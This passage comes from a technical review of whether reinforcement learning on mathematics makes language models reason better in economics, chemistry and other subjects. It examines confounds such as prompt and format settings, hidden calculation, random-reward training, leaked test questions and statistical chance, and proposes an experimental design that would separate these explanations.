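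The audits of frontier models include nothing for economics comparable to the physics re-grading. A high overall score on MMLU or MMLU-Pro implies that a model answers most economics questions correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model has improved as fast in economics as in mathematics. Once scores in both subjects are near the maximum, neither test can show a difference between them.

### Why broad strength does not show transfer

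A model that excels at both mathematics and physics might have learned to reason from mathematics problems and applied that skill to physics, or its reasoning training might equally have included thousands of physics problems. DeepSeek-AI published the make-up of DeepSeek-R1's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check which problems GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 was trained on.

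Unpublished problems prevent a model from repeating a solution it has seen, but the methods needed may still be in its training data. Raju found that removing web search and the background papers changed the agents' accuracy only slightly on average, and took this as a sign that the models had memorized much of the literature. The 98% may therefore depend heavily on physics knowledge acquired in pretraining.

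GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 used tools on the three benchmarks written by specialists, which further complicates the comparison. An agent that can run a program does not need to be good at arithmetic itself, and better arithmetic is one of the main ways mathematics training could raise a physics or chemistry score.

The most basic obstacle to measuring transfer is the lack of scores from the same model before its reasoning training, since the physics studies tested only finished products. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra does not solve this, because OpenAI may have changed the pretraining, the size and the training problems between the two. The open models in Hu and colleagues' survey are far weaker, but each has a known starting model and a published set of training problems, so a change in one of their scores can be traced to a particular training recipe.

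## Tests of other explanations for a higher subject score

A model's chemistry score can rise after reasoning training even if the model hasn't become better at reasoning about chemistry. The model may have learned to finish its answers in a form the grader can read, to make fewer arithmetic errors, or to retrieve an answer it saw in pretraining. The score may also have risen by chance, with no effect from the training. Researchers have tested most of these explanations, usually on mathematics benchmarks.

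### Answer format and output length

If a bad prompt or a short length limit lowers the starting score, almost any training will appear to help. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such settings matter. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers shifted its AIME 2024 score by up to eight points.

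They then retested about 30 models on six mathematics tests. They tuned the settings for each model, allowed most of them 32,768 tokens per answer, and averaged ten runs on the smaller tests and three on the larger ones. The table shows MATH500 scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | Alibaba's Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 and 83.9 | 77.1 |
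| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 12.0 | 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.9 | 84.1 to 87.9 | None |

Reinforcement learning still clearly improved the base models, but ordinary instruction tuning usually did as well or better. The exception was Open-Reasoner-Zero, the model at 83.9%. Most of the models trained from the distilled 1.5B model showed no significant gain, and only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the tests. It also gained the most among the mathematics models trained from this starting point that Hu and colleagues compared.

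Even with better settings, a base model's starting score can understate its ability. The smallest base model scored 3.3% while its Instruct version scored 57.5%, so the base model was probably still failing to give usable answers. One cause may be the chat template used with each question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official template sharply lowers the scores of its base models, which weren't pretrained with it. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it up to the score it already had without the template.

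Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers had understated the starting score, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. The comparison is limited because a better test set-up might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues could not check this without the trained models, so they ask researchers to release the models and their individual answers.

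The same problem affects tests outside mathematics. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) introduces DATPO, which explores more alternative solutions when a problem is hard. Yu, Jang and Yu trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 competition problems with DATPO and with older methods, including GRPO. *Where and What to Reward?* also trained this model on mathematics with a verifier, so the results can be compared directly.

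| Test | Study | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | *Where and What to Reward?* | 71.6 | 79.8 | +8.2 |
| MATH500 | Yu, Jang and Yu, GRPO | 39.9 | 75.5 | +35.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | *Where and What to Reward?* | 43.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Yu, Jang and Yu, GRPO | 24.2 | 35.9 | +11.7 |

On MATH500, the trained models score within five points of each other, but the two measurements of the same starting model differ by 32 points. Yu, Jang and Yu sampled at a temperature of 1 and allowed 2,048 tokens, settings that probably work poorly for a base model. Their starting score on GPQA Diamond is no better than guessing among four options. Their trained model would show no gain in science if it were compared with the higher starting score.

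Their MMLU-Pro results need the same caution, because the whole gain could have come from the base model learning to answer questions properly. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics with GRPO raised its score from 18.4% to 32.6%, and Yu, Jang and Yu take such gains as evidence that better mathematical reasoning generalizes to other domains. But Alibaba's 3B Instruct model scored higher than the trained base model, at 38.5% when measured by Guo and colleagues and 44.2% when measured by Liu and colleagues.

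To rule out this explanation, a study needs the starting model's best score, with the prompt, temperature and length limit chosen on questions outside the test. It should also count the answers that hit the limit or that the grader could not read, both before and after training. Liu and colleagues kept a similar count during WildSci training and found that readable answers explained only part of the early jump in score. These checks matter even more for relative gains, because one implausibly low starting score can dominate the average, as the ACPBench score did in the Transferability Index.

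### Hidden calculation

A model can score higher in economics because it has become better at algebra, which is a useful improvement but differs from better economic reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), where CoT stands for chain of thought, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answers reasoned in written steps and answers given at once. Working in steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

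"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. It divided the questions in these two benchmarks by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU and for most of the gain on MMLU-Pro. The division is imperfect because it depends partly on what the model wrote, so the same economics question could fall into different groups for two models.

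A further experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For school word problems, the model first wrote a short Python program as its plan. It then gave the answer directly, worked through the program in steps, or had a Python interpreter run it. Answering directly from the plan brought only part of the benefit. Working through the program in steps brought much more, and running it in the interpreter usually gave the best results. Sprague and colleagues conclude that written steps help mainly because they let a model carry out and keep track of a calculation.

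The 2024 experiments changed the prompt, not the training, so they can't show what reasoning training does. Results from models trained to reason are less one-sided. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised scores in most MMLU-Pro subjects, including economics. Longer reasoning evidently helps with more than physics and mathematics, although the economics gain may still come from questions that need calculation.

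EvoTD's results on SuperGPQA allow a rough test. Suppose its training on small programs helped only with questions that need calculation or formal reasoning, and helped equally with those questions in every discipline. Science gained 3.3 points, and 66% of its questions are of this kind, so each discipline should gain 3.3 points × (its share of such questions)/66%. Ye and colleagues, who ran the training, did not make the predictions below.

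| Discipline | Share needing calculation | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 55% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Economics | 20.5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Philosophy | Below 1% | About 0 | 0.8 |
| Law | Below 1% | About 0 | −0.4 |

Every prediction is within a point of the result, so hidden calculation could explain the whole pattern. However, a score in a discipline the size of economics has a standard error of 1.7 points, so this test is too weak to detect a small improvement in economic reasoning.

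A sharper test would have people sort the questions into three groups before any model answers them: calculation, such as finding the long-run mean of a series; recall, such as defining a concentration ratio; and questions that take several steps but no calculation, such as tracing who bears the cost of a tariff. The experimenter could then let both the starting and trained models run Python. If the chemistry gain disappears, it came mostly from carrying out calculations. If it remains, the trained model may be better at deciding what to calculate.

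### Random and wrong rewards

Training may raise a score through elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has. The most striking evidence for this comes from training with meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the paper's first version, rewarding wrong answers added 24.6 points and rewarding only the right format added 16.4.

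Part of this gain comes from prompting. The starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%. Compared with that score, the gain is about six points with random rewards and 14 with correct ones. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting meaningless filler text before each question raised the score by 19.4% (presumably percentage points) without any training. Adding an instruction to use Python raised it by 15.0%.

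Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far probabilities can move in one update. Random rewards should raise and lower a token's probability equally on average. But once the probability has risen past the upper limit, further rewards have no effect and penalties still lower it, so it falls on average. Likewise, a probability that has fallen past the lower limit rises on average, because only rewards still affect it.

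This treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with limits of 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.50 can pass both the lower limit, 0.40, and the upper limit, 0.60. A token at 0.85 can't pass its upper limit, 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1, so only the upward correction can apply to it. Habits that are already common therefore become more common. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of the solution without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and in this model the habit is associated with higher accuracy.

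Models without a useful habit to strengthen should gain little. Shao and colleagues found that rewards that worked for Qwen often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a much simpler setting, where a model chose between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model already preferred, while a standard older algorithm did not.

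Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and argue that this effect is too small to guide learning. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers more predictable, which does not always make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They propose instead that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage.

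Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after further training on selected data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the number of rewarded mistakes was the same for each. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a second set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The gain must therefore depend on something about the model itself, as well as on the quality of the answers it trains on.

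The size of the effect varies widely between runs and checkpoints. Training the later checkpoint on its own answers with random rewards raised its accuracy on arithmetic word problems by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%, but only because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three.

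In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since the model could not have learned arithmetic from random tokens, it may have learned to follow the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

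*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, considers the cause unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, links such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. Whatever the cause, training with random rewards can serve as a control in tests of transfer. If copies of a model trained with random rewards gain as much in economics as copies trained with correct ones, learning which mathematics answers are right did not produce the gain. The experiments above tested mathematics, code and simple lookup questions, so they do not show how large this effect is in academic subjects.

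### Leaked test questions

A model may also have seen the test during pretraining. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing a model the first 60% of a question and letting it continue. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B saw a question asking how many integers n greater than 1 meet a condition, with the condition cut off. It supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model reproduced the rest of the text exactly.

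| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Many of the transfer experiments, including those of Cheng, Li and Ma, started from Qwen2.5-7B, so some of their mathematics scores may include remembered answers. Both Qwen models failed completely on the two newer tests, so they are not simply good at guessing how a question ends.

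A leak cannot explain a gain by itself, because the starting model and the trained model share their pretraining. Training would also have to make the remembered answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards do this, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that they activate memorization shortcuts in Qwen models.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the pretraining data. Exact answers were rare, so they gave partial credit:

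reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (They add a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 100.4 instead of 100 earns about 0.80. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Reversing the rewards made performance collapse.

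Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are the main cause of the gains from random rewards on MATH500. The OLMo results show that this can't be the only cause, because random rewards sometimes helped a great deal on Mao's problems, which were also newly generated. The two findings may be compatible. Learning the answer format can help a lot when a model can already solve simple word problems but rarely gives a usable answer, and it helps little when the model makes mistakes in a ten-step calculation.

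Results on the two AIME exams add to the suspicion that some gains come from memorized questions. In Hochlehnert's retests, LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, trained from the same model, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. But Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on both, so reinforcement learning can produce gains on questions the model has not seen. Both exams are very short, however, and the 2025 exam may have been harder for these models.

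Wu and colleagues' audit covered only mathematics. MMLU-Pro questions may well have leaked too, since more than half come from the older MMLU and many others from a public website of worked problems. MMLU supplied 67% of the computer science questions, 53% of those in economics and 16% of those in chemistry. Ubukata and Liu filtered test questions out of the reasoning training data, but could not remove them from the pretraining data.

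An experimenter could apply the partial-question test to MMLU-Pro and compare the gain on questions the model can complete with the gain on the rest. The experimenter could also change the numbers in a question. If the series in the economics example equals 0.3 plus 0.5 times its previous value, instead of 0.2 plus 0.4 times, its long-run mean becomes 0.6. A model that has only memorized the original answer will still choose 0.33. Recall questions have no numbers to change, so the experimenter would have to write new ones about facts of similar difficulty.

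### Chance and the choice of subject

Even with a fair starting score and no leaks, a subject score can rise by luck. The best check is a paired test. Most questions carry no information about the change, because both versions of the model get them right or both get them wrong. McNemar's test looks only at the others. If b questions are newly right and c newly wrong, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

If training had no effect, each changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose that, of the 844 economics questions in MMLU-Pro, 60 become right and 40 become wrong. The score rises by 20/844, or 2.4 percentage points, and z = 20/√100 = 2.0. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if training had no effect, is about 0.046. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.057, so the result is borderline.

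The same 2.4 points would be much weaker evidence of a real improvement if more answers had changed. With 200 answers newly right and 180 newly wrong, z would be only 1.0. The two overall scores would be the same in both cases, which is another reason to publish the model's answer to every question.

Testing many subjects makes false findings more likely. If training had no effect and the 14 subject results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Sprague and colleagues applied it to 14 models on 13 datasets, giving a threshold of 0.05/182, or 0.00027. Only 59 of the 182 comparisons passed, and 26 of those were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

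With 14 subjects, the threshold is 0.0036, so z must reach about 2.9. In the economics example, about 65 of the 100 changed answers would have to be improvements, which would be a gain of 3.6 points. The chemistry gain after training on small programs was about three standard errors, so it would just pass. A researcher who names one subject in advance can use the ordinary threshold. Neither method protects against errors in the tables, such as the swapped subject labels in the graph-training study.

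Subject scores from small samples are too imprecise to be of much use. To save computing time, Yu, Jang and Yu tested models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions in the original subject proportions. That leaves about 47 questions in chemistry, 35 in economics and 17 in computer science. At 50% accuracy, an economics score would have a standard error of 8.5 points. They sensibly report only the overall score. Even on that score, DATPO beat the next best method by only 0.4 points, or two questions, with the 4B model, and trailed it by 0.1 points with the 3B model. Each model answered every question eight times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from having only 500 questions.

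McNemar's test also does not account for variation between training runs. It can show that one trained model differs from its starting model, but another run of the same recipe might give a different result. The 1.5B models trained on two parts of WildSci scored six points apart in computer science, and Mao's runs with random rewards differed by far more. The experimenter has to repeat the training to measure this variation, because retesting one trained model does not reveal it.

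### A design that separates the explanations

One experiment could test all of these explanations. The experimenter would start with an instruction-tuned model, and a base model for comparison, and train several copies of each on mathematics with correct rewards and the same number with random rewards. All the copies and the instruction-tuned starting model would then take the same tests, with the questions sorted beforehand into recall, calculation and other reasoning. The experimenter would repeat this in a second model family, because results from Qwen models often don't hold in other families.

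| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Format and length | The gain disappears against a starting model with its best prompt and enough tokens |
| Hidden calculation | The gain is confined to calculation questions and shrinks when both models can run Python |
| Elicitation | The copies trained with random rewards gain about as much |
| Leaked questions | The gain appears on questions the model can complete from memory, but not on altered or new ones |
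| Chance | The gain fails the paired test or varies in sign between training runs |
| Better reasoning in the subject | The gain extends to new questions that take several steps but no calculation, and needs correct rewards |

More than one row may apply. A chemistry gain could be half calculation and half format, and the design would measure each part.

Shao and colleagues recommend the random-reward control in the ICML version of *Spurious Rewards*. It works because a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, as Mao and colleagues prove. Their proof holds only if nothing else in the training depends on the correct answers, including when to stop. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score breaks this condition, so experimenters must fix the number of training steps in advance. Random rewards can also damage a model, which would make correct rewards look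 better than they are. The copies trained with correct rewards should therefore beat both the random-reward copies and the tuned starting model.

The number of training runs needed depends on how much scores vary between runs. If economics scores have a standard deviation of two points between runs, comparing five runs of each kind gives a difference in mean scores with a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or 1.3 points, from this variation alone. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

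Sorting the questions also makes real effects easier to detect. SuperGPQA has 873 economics questions, of which about 179 need calculation or formal reasoning. Suppose training adds five points on those and nothing on the rest, and 12% of all answers change. The net gain is about nine questions. Across the whole subject, z is 9/√105, or 0.9, which looks like chance. On the calculation questions alone, it is about 9/√21, or 2.0. A reader who saw only the unsorted score would miss a real improvement in calculation, or an equally large improvement in economic reasoning confined to a similar share of the questions.
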